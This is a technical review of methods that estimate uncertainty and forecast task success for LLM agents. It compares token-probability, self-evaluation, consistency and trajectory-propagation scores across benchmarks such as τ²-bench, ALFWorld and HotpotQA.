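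Entropy can also be high because several actions would work. Suppose an agent needs a customer's order and can either ask for the order number or look up the order by e-mail address. If the model gives each option a probability of one half, the entropy is high, although both are fine. Oh and colleagues point out that the score cannot distinguish this case from one in which the agent is uncertain about what to do. Semantic entropy would not help, because it groups outputs by meaning, and the two actions have different meanings even though they serve the same purpose.

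Sampling also takes more work, because every rerun of the task needs a fresh customer and a database restored to its starting state. A simulation can provide both, but an agent serving a real customer can't book the same flight ten times to check whether it acts consistently.

### A first test with two large models

Oh and colleagues tested three scores on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent has to follow a company's policy, talk to a customer played by a language model, and use tools to look up and change records. A program checks whether the run succeeded, for example by comparing the final database with the correct one. The test used 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks, from two of the benchmark's three domains, with one run per task.

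The first two scores, average negative log probability and average entropy over the five most likely tokens, came from the agent's token probabilities. For the third, the agent stated after each turn how likely its current action was to be correct. Oh and colleagues averaged each score over the turns. The AUROC values below measure how well each average separates successful runs from failed ones.

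| Model and domain | Success rate | Log probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Only the scores for GPT-4.1 on telecom had a statistically significant correlation with success. The AUROC values in the last row look similar, but Kimi-K2.5 failed only about four of the 114 telecom tasks, so its values depend almost entirely on where those few runs rank.

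Plotting the scores turn by turn did not help either, because the average uncertainty of successful and failed runs overlapped throughout. In one telecom comparison, uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so an agent can apparently become more certain while it is going wrong. Oh and colleagues therefore argue that a score should treat actions that gather information differently from actions that commit to an outcome, but they have not yet tested a method that does so.

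In a survey of 44 agent benchmarks, only four graded every turn. This is partly why tests of uncertainty in agents mostly check whether uncertainty scores predict the outcome of the whole task.

### Turning scores for answers into scores for runs

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, August 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering five models: gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. It used tasks from all three domains of τ²-bench, including 50 airline tasks, and 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a tool-calling benchmark. Each model did every task once at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, and three more times with some randomness. The comparison tested how well each score predicted whether the first run succeeded.

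Bouchard and Chauhan computed the token-probability scores using only the tokens of each action, meaning the tool call or the message to the user, and left out any reasoning before it. The agents wrote their tool calls as ordinary text so that the probabilities would be available and comparable for all five models. The researchers scored each turn in three ways, using the raw probability of the action, its length-normalized probability, and a confidence score based on the entropy of the five most likely tokens. To get one number for the run, they took the first turn's score, the last turn's score, or the mean or minimum across turns.

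For self-evaluation, the model read the company policy, the list of tools, and the transcript up to its own last action. The transcript stopped there so that a customer's thanks or complaint wouldn't reveal the result. For P(True), the model was asked whether the agent had completed the task. For stated confidence, it answered yes or no and gave the probability that its answer was right, so "no" with a probability of 0.9 became a confidence of 0.1 that the agent had completed the task.

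The six consistency scores all compare the first run with each of the other three and average the results, but they differ in what they compare. Suppose that in the first run an agent greets the customer, looks up a booking, searches for flights, changes the booking and confirms the change. In the second run it greets the customer, looks up the booking, searches twice and reports that no seat is free.

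| Consistency score | What it measures | Value for the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | Probability, from an entailment model, that the closing messages don't contradict each other | Low |
| First action | Whether both runs begin with the same type of action | 1 |
| Action set | Action types found in both runs, as a share of those found in either | 0.75 |
| Action frequency | 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between how often each type occurs | 0.88 |
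| Action order | 1 minus the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the longer sequence's length | 0.80 |
| Judged equivalence | Whether a language model finds that both runs reach the same outcome | 0 |

The four scores based on action types are high even though only one customer got a new flight. They also leave out the details of tool calls, so all four could equal 1 if both runs had changed the booking but to different days. Judged equivalence is meant to catch such differences and to count runs that reach the same result by different routes as equivalent.

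### Token probabilities depend on which turns count

Three token-probability scores, four ways of combining turns, and 20 pairs of model and dataset give 240 AUROC values. Of these, 91 were below 0.5, meaning failed runs tended to get higher confidence than successful ones, and 21 had a 95% confidence interval entirely below 0.5. If all the scores were noise, about 120 values would fall below 0.5 and about six would have such an interval. So the scores carry some information overall, but in some settings they seem to give failed runs higher confidence more than chance would explain. This comparison is rough because many of the 240 values come from the same runs and so aren't independent.

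Changing how the turns are combined can reverse a result:

| Model and domain | Score for each turn | First turn | Mean | Minimum | Last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, telecom | Raw probability | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| gpt-4o-mini, retail | Length-normalized probability | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| gpt-4o-mini, telecom | Length-normalized probability | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

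In the first row, the same token probabilities from the same runs give an AUROC of 0.725 or 0.228, depending only on whether the researchers average all turns or use just the first. In the other two rows, which share a model, taking the minimum is the best rule in one domain and the worst in the other.

The number of turns may explain part of this last reversal. The more turns a run has, the lower its minimum is likely to be, so short runs tend to get higher scores. In retail, gpt-4o-mini's failed runs averaged 15.7 turns and its successful runs 11.1. In telecom, the failed runs were shorter, averaging 14.1 turns compared with 16.1. Length would therefore help the score distinguish failed runs from successful ones in retail, but make this harder in telecom.

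Token probabilities did best on BFCL-v4, where the mean or minimum of the entropy score reached 0.65 to 0.71 for three models. On τ²-bench, the best fixed choice, the raw probability of the last action, averaged only 0.53 over the 15 pairs of model and domain. Adaptations of methods that pass uncertainty from step to step averaged at most 0.43. Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that anyone who uses token probabilities should first check the rule for combining turns on their own model and domain. That check requires labelled runs, which removes some of the appeal of a score that otherwise takes no extra work.

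### Asking the agent about its finished work

Self-evaluation worked much better on BFCL-v4. P(True) scored 0.75 to 0.85 for all five models, and stated confidence scored at least 0.75 for three of them. These figures are comparable to the averages for semantic entropy and P(True) on short answers, so self-evaluation can still work when applied to a sequence of tool calls instead of a single answer.

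The table shows the AUROC of P(True) on all four datasets. For τ²-bench, it also shows a baseline that Bouchard and Chauhan calculated, which gives higher confidence to runs with fewer turns.

| Score and dataset | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), BFCL-v4 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| P(True), airline | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
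| P(True), telecom | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| P(True), retail | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Fewer turns, airline | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Fewer turns, telecom | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Fewer turns, retail | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

On airline tasks, P(True) scored below 0.5 for three of the five models. A model's skill at the task doesn't predict how well it judges its own work. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but P(True) scored 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3.

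Counting turns did better than P(True) in nine of the 15 comparisons on τ²-bench, and averaged 0.66 compared with 0.59. P(True) may still contain information that the turn count lacks, but Bouchard and Chauhan compared the two only side by side, so their results can't show whether it does. Like a probe that predicts an agent's failure, the turn count may mainly reflect how hard the task is.

In both telecom and retail, these results are mostly higher than those Oh and colleagues got by asking for confidence after every turn and averaging the replies. A single question about the finished run may work better because an action can look reasonable when the agent takes it and turn out to be wrong later. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different models.

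Self-evaluation was not reliably calibrated. On τ²-bench, expected calibration error (ECE) was as low as 0.05 for gpt-4o-mini's stated confidence in the telecom domain but reached 0.56 in other settings. A confidence of 80% can therefore be badly misleading even where the scores rank trajectories usefully.

### Comparing repeated runs

Measuring consistency between runs gave some of the best results on τ²-bench. On airline tasks, judged equivalence reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B (interval 0.73 to 0.98), and agreement between action sets reached 0.82 for gpt-oss-20b. On BFCL-v4, comparing actions or whole trajectories gave about 0.71 to 0.77 for four of the five models.

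For all five models on airline tasks, the best consistency score had a higher AUROC than the better of the two self-evaluation scores. The difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B, at 0.44 with an interval from 0.24 to 0.61. The other four differences were between 0.08 and 0.18, and each interval included zero.

Agreement between final messages was the weakest of the three kinds of consistency on average, at 0.60. It copies short-answer methods most directly, since it treats the final message as the answer. But that message only describes what the agent did, and an agent that refunds the wrong order may end with the same confirmation as one that refunds the right order. The method still worked well in some settings, reaching 0.83 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks and 0.76 for gpt-4o-mini on retail tasks.

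First-action agreement performed close to chance on τ²-bench because the first action is nearly always a message to the user, so almost all runs agree.

Consistency scores can miss repeated errors in agent runs, as they can in short answers. An agent that wrongly refuses a request for the same reason every time gets a perfect consistency score. Bouchard and Chauhan grouped pairs of runs on τ²-bench by whether each run succeeded. The judge rated the two runs as having the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both succeeded, 22% where one succeeded and one failed, and 40% where both failed.

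These percentages suggest when the score should break down. Suppose every run of every task succeeds with probability p. The expected agreement is then

for a successful first run: 0.95p + 0.22(1 − p)
for a failed first run: 0.22p + 0.40(1 − p)

Successful and failed runs agree with their repeats equally often when p is about 0.20. Below that, failed runs agree more often, so the score ranks them above successful ones. This fits the worst result for judged equivalence that Bouchard and Chauhan discuss, an AUROC of 0.34 for gpt-4o-mini on telecom, where the model completed 11% of the tasks. The calculation is too pessimistic for real tasks because they vary in difficulty, and most successes come from tasks the model can usually do. Still, consistency is a doubtful choice for tasks that an agent seldom completes.

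The judge, a small Gemini model, seems adequate. Where the database could show whether two runs ended with the same result, 88% of the pairs it called equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 93% of all equivalent pairs. But this check left out pairs in which neither run reached the correct database state, and those pairs cause the reversal.

Part of the measured inconsistency comes from the simulated customer, whose replies change with the agent's wording. To isolate the agent's own inconsistency, Bouchard and Chauhan kept gpt-4o-mini's airline transcripts fixed and resampled only the next action at each of 647 decision points. Agreement among the resampled actions had an AUROC of at most 0.59. They interpret the higher AUROC from full reruns as a sign that later events add information. But for the same model and tasks, judged equivalence across full reruns reached only 0.65, with an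 interval from 0.46 to 0.81, so the evidence for a gap is weak.

More reruns might help. Averaged over τ²-bench, judged equivalence rose from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three, and it was still rising for several models. At 0.68, it only slightly beat counting turns, which needs no extra runs.

### Why the averages look better than the methods

Bouchard and Chauhan summarize their results by family. They take each family's best score on each of the 20 pairs of model and dataset, then average those scores.

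| Family | Scores to choose from | Extra runs | Average of the best scores | Highest single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Self-evaluation | 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement of actions | 4 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement of final messages | 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Judged equivalence | 1 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

These averages overstate how well any family with more than one score would work in practice, because they use whichever score did best in each case, while a user has to pick one beforehand. P(True) alone averages 0.64, but switching to stated confidence wherever that did better raises the average to 0.69. The effect is larger for token probabilities. On τ²-bench, choosing the best combination for each model and domain gives 0.62, compared with 0.53 for the best single combination used throughout.

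Even useless scores would look better than chance by this method. Suppose 12 scores contain no information, and their AUROCs vary independently around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, which is typical of the larger datasets here. On average, the best of the 12 would have an AUROC of about 0.58. The effect is smaller for the real scores because they resemble one another, but it could account for much of the family's lead over chance.

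The last two rows are ordinary averages of one score each, so it is fair to conclude that judged equivalence outperforms final messages. The figure for agreement of actions is slightly higher, but it benefits from being chosen from four scores.

Small samples also make the rankings within each column of results uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B completed only 10 of the 50 airline tasks, so moving one of those 10 runs from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.10. In eight of the 20 pairs of model and dataset, fewer than 20 runs had the rarer outcome, and the typical 95% interval extended 0.17 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.10 in the other 12. The best score still clearly beat chance in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the runs contain usable signs of failure, but the results can't reliably show which score detects them best.

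### Short tasks, scored afterwards

Both studies calculate their scores after the run has ended, when the agent has already issued the refund or changed the booking. Such scores can help a person decide which finished runs to inspect, but Bouchard and Chauhan warn that they have not tested whether acting on a score during a run would prevent harm. Of their main scores, only those based on the first turn are available before the agent does most of its work.

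The success labels are also flawed. A simulated customer can cause a failure by giving wrong information, and in some retail tasks success depends partly on a language model's judgment. Neither flaw depends on the agent's uncertainty, so both limit how well any uncertainty score can predict the labels.

The agents in the larger study were mostly small models, and even GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 are well behind the best models available today. Their runs on τ²-bench were also short, with average lengths of about 9 to 25 turns, for requests that a human service worker could probably handle in minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates that public models succeed half of the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. This estimate is based on a new set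 of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A good uncertainty score would be most useful on tasks with even odds of success, but we can learn little from these results about how the scores would perform on such tasks. Self-evaluation would have to find a mistake in a far longer transcript. Three extra runs would still quadruple the cost, but each run would cover more than a day's skilled work instead of a short service call. Two good solutions to a large programming task may also differ in so many ways that a judge can't easily tell whether they are equivalent.

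## Agents: from confidence in each step to the success of the whole task

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, no step affects another, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes 61% of 50-step tasks (0.99⁵⁰) and 37% of 100-step tasks. Small errors in estimating the step rate also compound, so if the true rate is 97%, the agent completes only 22% of 50-step tasks.

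This arithmetic suggests a simple way to forecast whether a task will succeed, which is to have the agent state its confidence in each step and a program multiply the numbers. Unlike most of the scores that Bouchard and Chauhan tested, the running product is available before the agent has issued the refund or changed the booking. But the stated confidence may be wrong at each step, and in real tasks the steps affect one another.

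### Calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated forecast

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to prove that the product of the step confidences can be wrong even if each confidence is calibrated. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and one toss of a fair coin decides both. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half of the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is calibrated, and the product is 1/4. But the steps always succeed or fail together, so the task's true chance of success is 1/2. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, a confidence of 1/2 in each is still calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

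For any two steps with true success rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The coin examples are the extreme cases, where ρ is 1 and −1. If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time and ρ is 0.3, both succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 81% if the steps are independent.

Multiplication does work with the right numbers. Let qₜ be the chance that step t succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. Then

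P(all T steps succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

holds however the steps are linked. In the first coin example q₂ is 1, so the product is 1/2, as it should be. Ordinary step calibration doesn't require an agent to state these conditional probabilities, and an agent often can't tell whether its earlier steps were right.

The proof also assumes that the task succeeds exactly when every step does, so a failed step cannot be repaired. This assumption is false for agents that can retry a failed tool call or change their plan. A step could instead count as successful if the task can still succeed afterwards. The second coin example then no longer works, because a first step that guarantees the second will fail counts as a failure. But nobody can observe during a task whether a step meets this definition, and estimating it is as hard as forecasting the outcome.

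### Linked errors make the product too low

Early errors often cause later ones, which concentrates errors in the same runs and leaves more runs free of errors than if the steps were independent. Multiplying the steps' true success rates therefore underestimates the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose the first step succeeds 90% of the time, and the second succeeds 95% of the time after a correct first step but only 50% of the time after a wrong one. The second step's overall success rate is 90.5%, so the product is 81.5%. The true chance that both succeed is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The product is too low because the 90.5% already includes the harm from early errors, and multiplying by 90% counts some of it again.

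Lin and colleagues extend this to any number of steps. If pₖ is the overall success rate of step k, Rₖ₋₁ the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρₖ the correlation between those two outcomes, then

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

When ρₖ is positive, the correct factor qₖ is larger than pₖ. The last square root is 1 when half of the runs are still free of errors and 3 when only a tenth are, so even a weak correlation can matter late in a long task.

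If the product of the stated confidences is far too high, this therefore suggests that the model is overconfident at individual steps. To measure both effects, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions, with 150 chains in each of four settings. A chain succeeds if all four answers are right. The table compares the calibration error (ECE) of the product with that of a logistic regression fitted to the mean, minimum, maximum, product and number of the stated confidences.

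| Questions | Context | Answers right | Chains right | ECE of product | ECE of regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Shared | 78.2% | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Separate | 79.2% | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| TriviaQA | Shared | 74.0% | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| TriviaQA | Separate | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.175 |

The model's stated confidences ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, far above its accuracy. The regression removed most of the error without modeling any link between answers, so most of the error came from overconfidence.

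Errors were measurably correlated only for mathematics questions in a shared context, where the correlation was 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). In that setting, the forecast success rate, calculated by multiplying the stated confidences, averaged 0.840. The product of the actual accuracies was 0.372, so overconfidence raised the forecast by 0.468. The correlation between errors raised actual success from 0.372 to 0.420, which reduced the overestimate by 0.048. Lin and colleagues describe both amounts as parts of the overestimate in their summary, but their formula subtracts the second from the first, leaving an overestimate of 0.420.

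The weak links between errors are unsurprising because the questions were unrelated. An agent's later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones, so this experiment provides little evidence about how strongly errors are linked in real tasks.

### From underconfidence to overconfidence

An agent can also forecast the success of the whole task directly at every step. Such forecasts are calibrated if, at each step t separately,

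P(task succeeds | forecast at step t is r) = r

Lin and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-32B on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agent had at most six steps, and at each one it could search for a passage or give its final answer. It also stated at each step the probability that its final answer would be correct. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

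The 954 forecasts, pooled together, had a calibration error of 0.125 against the final outcomes, but the results for each step look quite different. The last two columns show the average forecast minus the actual success rate, before and after a correction.

| Step | Runs | Actual success | Average forecast | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.657 | 0.490 | −0.166 | −0.072 |
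| 2 | 299 | 0.659 | 0.634 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.680 | 0.842 | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.345 | 0.624 | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.276 | 0.559 | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.133 | 0.453 | +0.320 | +0.414 |

The agent was underconfident at first and overconfident later, and the pooled figure shows neither the direction of the errors nor the change.

The drift seems to have two causes. From step 1 to step 3, the forecasts rise from 0.49 to 0.84 on mostly the same runs, while the success rate hardly changes. After step 3, the easy questions have dropped out, and although the agent becomes less confident on those that remain, its success rate is far lower than its forecasts. All the forecasts from step 4 onwards come from only 55 runs, so the exact size of the late gaps is uncertain. There is little doubt that the gap grows, because it was 0.381 larger at steps 4 to 6 than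 at steps 1 and 2, with an interval from 0.248 to 0.505.

The correction was isotonic regression, which replaces each forecast with the success rate of similar forecasts in labelled data while preserving their order. It cut the pooled error to 0.028, but overconfidence barely changed at step 4 and got worse at steps 5 and 6. Runs with forecasts averaging 0.49 at step 1 succeeded 66% of the time, while runs with forecasts averaging 0.45 at step 6 succeeded 13% of the time. To raise the first group of forecasts and lower the second, a correction would need the step number as well as the forecast.

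Lin and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered more of the same questions correctly (71.7%) but judged its chances of success less well, with a pooled error of 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, and its overconfidence again grew during the run, from 0.245 early to 0.608 late. The late figure rests on only 13 forecasts, because the runs averaged 2.7 steps.

### Elapsed steps and total length

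The step number is a natural baseline for such forecasts because it is easy to compute and unfinished runs become less likely to succeed as it grows. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that used only this number. On HotpotQA, its pooled calibration error was 0.046, lower than the 0.125 of Qwen's own forecasts. Its AUROC was 0.562, compared with 0.591 for the forecasts. Neither difference was significant after correction for twelve comparisons. The running product of step confidences ranked runs significantly better than the step number, with an AUROC of 0.630.

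A second baseline also used the run's total number of steps, and its AUROC was 0.645. Unlike the number of steps elapsed, the total is unknown until the run ends, so this baseline can't be used during a task. Using the total earlier would also partly reveal the outcome, because runs with exactly three steps succeeded 77.1% of the time, while runs that reached the six-step limit succeeded only 13.3% of the time. Many of the six-step runs never gave an answer.

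The turn-count baseline in the previous section was legitimate because Bouchard and Chauhan computed both it and the competing scores after the runs had ended. A baseline should use all the information available when the score is computed, and no more.

Grouping forecasts by the fraction of the run completed has the same flaw. It makes Qwen look overconfident in the first quarter of its HotpotQA runs, although Qwen was underconfident at step 1. This happens because only runs with at least four steps have a forecast in their first quarter, and most of those runs failed.

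### Household tasks with up to 50 steps

HotpotQA runs are too short to show much about long tasks, so Lin and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B completed 51.4% of 512 runs, which averaged 33.5 steps, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 31.7% of 416 runs, which averaged 38.3 steps.

Qwen's forecasts of task success were too low by 0.117 on average in the first ten steps and too high by 0.420 in the last ten. Llama's were too high throughout, by 0.301 early and 0.832 late. But both models were underconfident in individual steps, and more so towards the end. Using data on one kind of confidence to correct the other would therefore make it worse.

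The table shows the pooled calibration error and AUROC of four forecasts of task success.

| Forecast | Qwen, error | Qwen, AUROC | Llama, error | Llama, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| Stated, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.549 | <0.001 | 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

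The step number beat the agents' own forecasts on both measures. It works well here because successful runs end early and failing runs continue to the limit. The product of step confidences also ranks fairly well, possibly because each confidence below one shrinks it, so it also tracks the number of steps taken.

These AUROC values compare forecasts from different steps as well as from the same step. The step number gives all runs at the same step the same forecast, so it can't help a user choose between two runs that have both reached step 20. Stated confidence might still help with that choice, even for Llama, despite its AUROC of 0.293. Llama's forecasts rose from about 0.6 early in the runs to more than 0.8 late, when most of the remaining runs were going to fail. That rise alone could push the pooled AUROC below 0.5, even if the forecasts ranked runs correctly at every step.

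ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate how many steps remain to the goal. Lin and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it increased this number. For Qwen, multiplying the true success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, but the actual chance of having made no wrong step was 0.622. At 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. The product was too low in both cases, as the formula predicts when errors are linked.

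Part of the link between steps comes from some games being harder than others. In repeated runs of the same game, the correlation between whether a step was right and whether the steps before it were right was only 0.035 for Qwen and not clearly above zero for Llama. This correlation depends heavily on what counts as a wrong step. When a step counted as right only if it made progress, the correlation rose to 0.395 for Qwen and 0.265 for Llama.

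The agents' first wrong steps came early, on average 35% of the way through the affected runs for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models stated confidences of about 0.85 in those steps. In about 60% of the affected runs, the agent later got back to its earlier distance from the goal, but no more than 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing the damage. Hard games could also cause both the errors and the failures.

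The assumption behind the product also fits these figures poorly. Of Qwen's 512 runs, 201 contained a wrong step, and about 20 of those still succeeded. About 263 runs succeeded in total, so roughly 68 must have failed without a wrong step, probably by using up their 50 steps without getting closer to the goal.

Even a well-calibrated forecast of failure would not be enough to decide when to interrupt an agent, because two runs that are equally likely to fail may differ in how much harm the failure would do. One agent may be about to open the wrong file, while the other is about to email the wrong person. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the expected result of stepping in with the expected result of letting the agent continue.

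### Passing uncertainty along the trajectory

One response to linked steps is to let doubt about earlier steps count towards later ones. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty about the decision yₜ at step t of a task x into two parts:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σᵢ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), summed over i = 1, …, t − 1

The first term is the entropy of the current decision given what the agent has already done, and ordinary single-answer scores estimate this entropy. The second adds up mutual information, which measures how much knowing an earlier decision reduces uncertainty about the current one. For example, if an agent is unsure which of two directories to search and its next command depends on that choice, the next command is uncertain too.

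Calculating the second part exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp instead samples ten decisions at each step of a run and picks one to continue with. It does this for ten runs. For each earlier step, it estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the sampled decisions differ from the one it picked.

The current decision cancels out of this estimate, so UProp doesn't measure whether the later step depends on the earlier one. In effect, it counts the disagreement at each step again at every later step, then adjusts for the length of the run. Early disagreement therefore counts more, whether or not it affected what followed.

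On AgentBench-OS, a set of Linux command-line tasks, UProp averaged an AUROC of 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven single-answer scores, predictive entropy averaged over steps. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, the corresponding figures were 0.628 and 0.593. UProp did slightly worse than the best competing score for one model on each benchmark.

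Duan and colleagues also report that removing inherited uncertainty lowers UProp's AUROC on AgentBench-OS by an average of 5.3 points. Without it, UProp does worse than averaging entropy over the steps, and full UProp beats that average by only 2.3 points. UProp requires 600 sampled decisions and ten complete runs for a six-step task. Its derivation also assumes that the same decisions always produce the same response from the environment, which is not true when the environment includes customers.

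SAUP, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, weights the uncertainty of some steps more heavily than others. According to Duan and colleagues, it predicts the weights with a trained hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. These weights could let one critical step outweigh many routine ones, but the method requires labelled runs from the same kind of task. Bouchard and Chauhan's adaptations of such methods did worse than chance on average.

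Ma, Cao and colleagues argue that a step's most important predecessor is often not the one just before it. In *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026), they present RUPA, which turns a run into a graph. Its nodes are the agent's actions, tool calls and results, and the user's messages. Links connect a step to earlier ones that it repeats, extends or responds to. Each node starts with its own uncertainty, using entropy for the agent's text and warning signs such as failed calls or empty results for the tools. The uncertainty inherited by step t is a weighted average over the linked earlier steps i:

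Gₜ = Σᵢ wᵢₜ (Pᵢ + Qᵢₜ) / Σᵢ wᵢₜ

Pᵢ is the uncertainty stored at step i, and Qᵢₜ is a penalty for straying from the original goal. The weight wᵢₜ depends on the kind of link and shrinks by a fifth with each further step back. A link has a strength of 0.95 if one step repeats another, and 0.35 if one only comes directly before the other.

Suppose an agent repeats a tool call it made two steps earlier. The earlier call had an uncertainty of 0.8, and the step in between had an uncertainty of 0.2. If nothing else affects the weights and there is no goal penalty, the earlier call has a weight of 0.76 and the step in between has a weight of 0.35. The inherited uncertainty is their weighted average, 0.61, compared with 0.50 for a plain average. RUPA mixes this value with a running average over the whole history and adds the current step's own uncertainty.

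Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with Tracer, which combines warning signs from the whole interaction, and with both earlier methods. They tested the methods on six open models doing customer service tasks (τ²-bench), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and general assistant tasks (GAIA). The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Method | τ²-bench | Terminal-Bench 2 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
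| Entropy | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Sequence probability | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| SAUP | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Tracer | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| UProp | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| RUPA | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

All four trajectory methods beat entropy on τ²-bench and GAIA, but UProp did no better than entropy on Terminal-Bench 2. The paper claims that RUPA was best on every benchmark and model family, but RUPA had the highest AUROC in only 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On τ²-bench, UProp beat RUPA for two models, with AUROCs of 0.887 versus 0.877 for Gemma4-31B and 0.716 versus 0.577 for GPT-oss-120B.

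The links do seem to help. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the real links with random ones lowered RUPA's average AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681. But RUPA may partly be detecting when an agent is stuck repeating a failed command, which also makes the run longer. None of the five competing methods simply counts steps, so the comparison can't show how much RUPA adds to a step count.

RUPA also gave better warnings than the other methods when it saw only the beginning of a run. Some of these tests cut every run at a fixed percentage of its length, which reveals the total length. If the first fifth of a run has ten steps, for example, the whole run must have 50. The tests that cut every run after the same number of steps avoid this problem.

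The most practical evidence comes from using the score during the task. At each step, the agent sampled several actions and took the one with the lowest uncertainty. With Qwen3.5-27B on Terminal-Bench 2, the agent completed 10.5% of the tasks when it chose at random, 14.1% when it chose by entropy and 21.3% when it chose by RUPA. With MiniMax-M2.7, the gain over random choice was smaller, from 22.5% to 27.0%.

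### Learning from whole trajectories

Another approach gives up on a fixed rule for combining steps and learns one from finished runs. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps the fixed rules and measures calibration separately for the last, lowest and average step confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead use 48 features of a run's token probabilities and length. Nineteen describe how confidence changes from step to step, 14 describe the first and last steps, ten describe how steady the probabilities are within a step, and five describe the number of steps and their lengths. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), is a logistic regression on these features x:

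confidence = σ(w · x + b)

This formula has the same form as a linear probe, but it uses these features instead of activations. Training on labelled runs sets the weights w and the constant b. One version uses all the features, and another keeps only the most useful. The regression needs no sampling, and it has few weights, so it suits datasets of a few hundred runs. With 100 to 400 labelled runs, its errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks trained on the same task.

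Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks, with at most 500 tasks from each. The version with selected features had calibration errors of 0.031 to 0.142 and AUROCs of 0.644 to 0.816. Seven of the benchmarks consist of factual, scientific or mathematical questions, which the agent answered using code and search. GAIA, with 165 tasks, was the only one they chose to test long plans and the use of several tools. HTC had its worst calibration on GAIA, although its error of 0.142 was much lower than the 0.382 for the average token probability of the last step.

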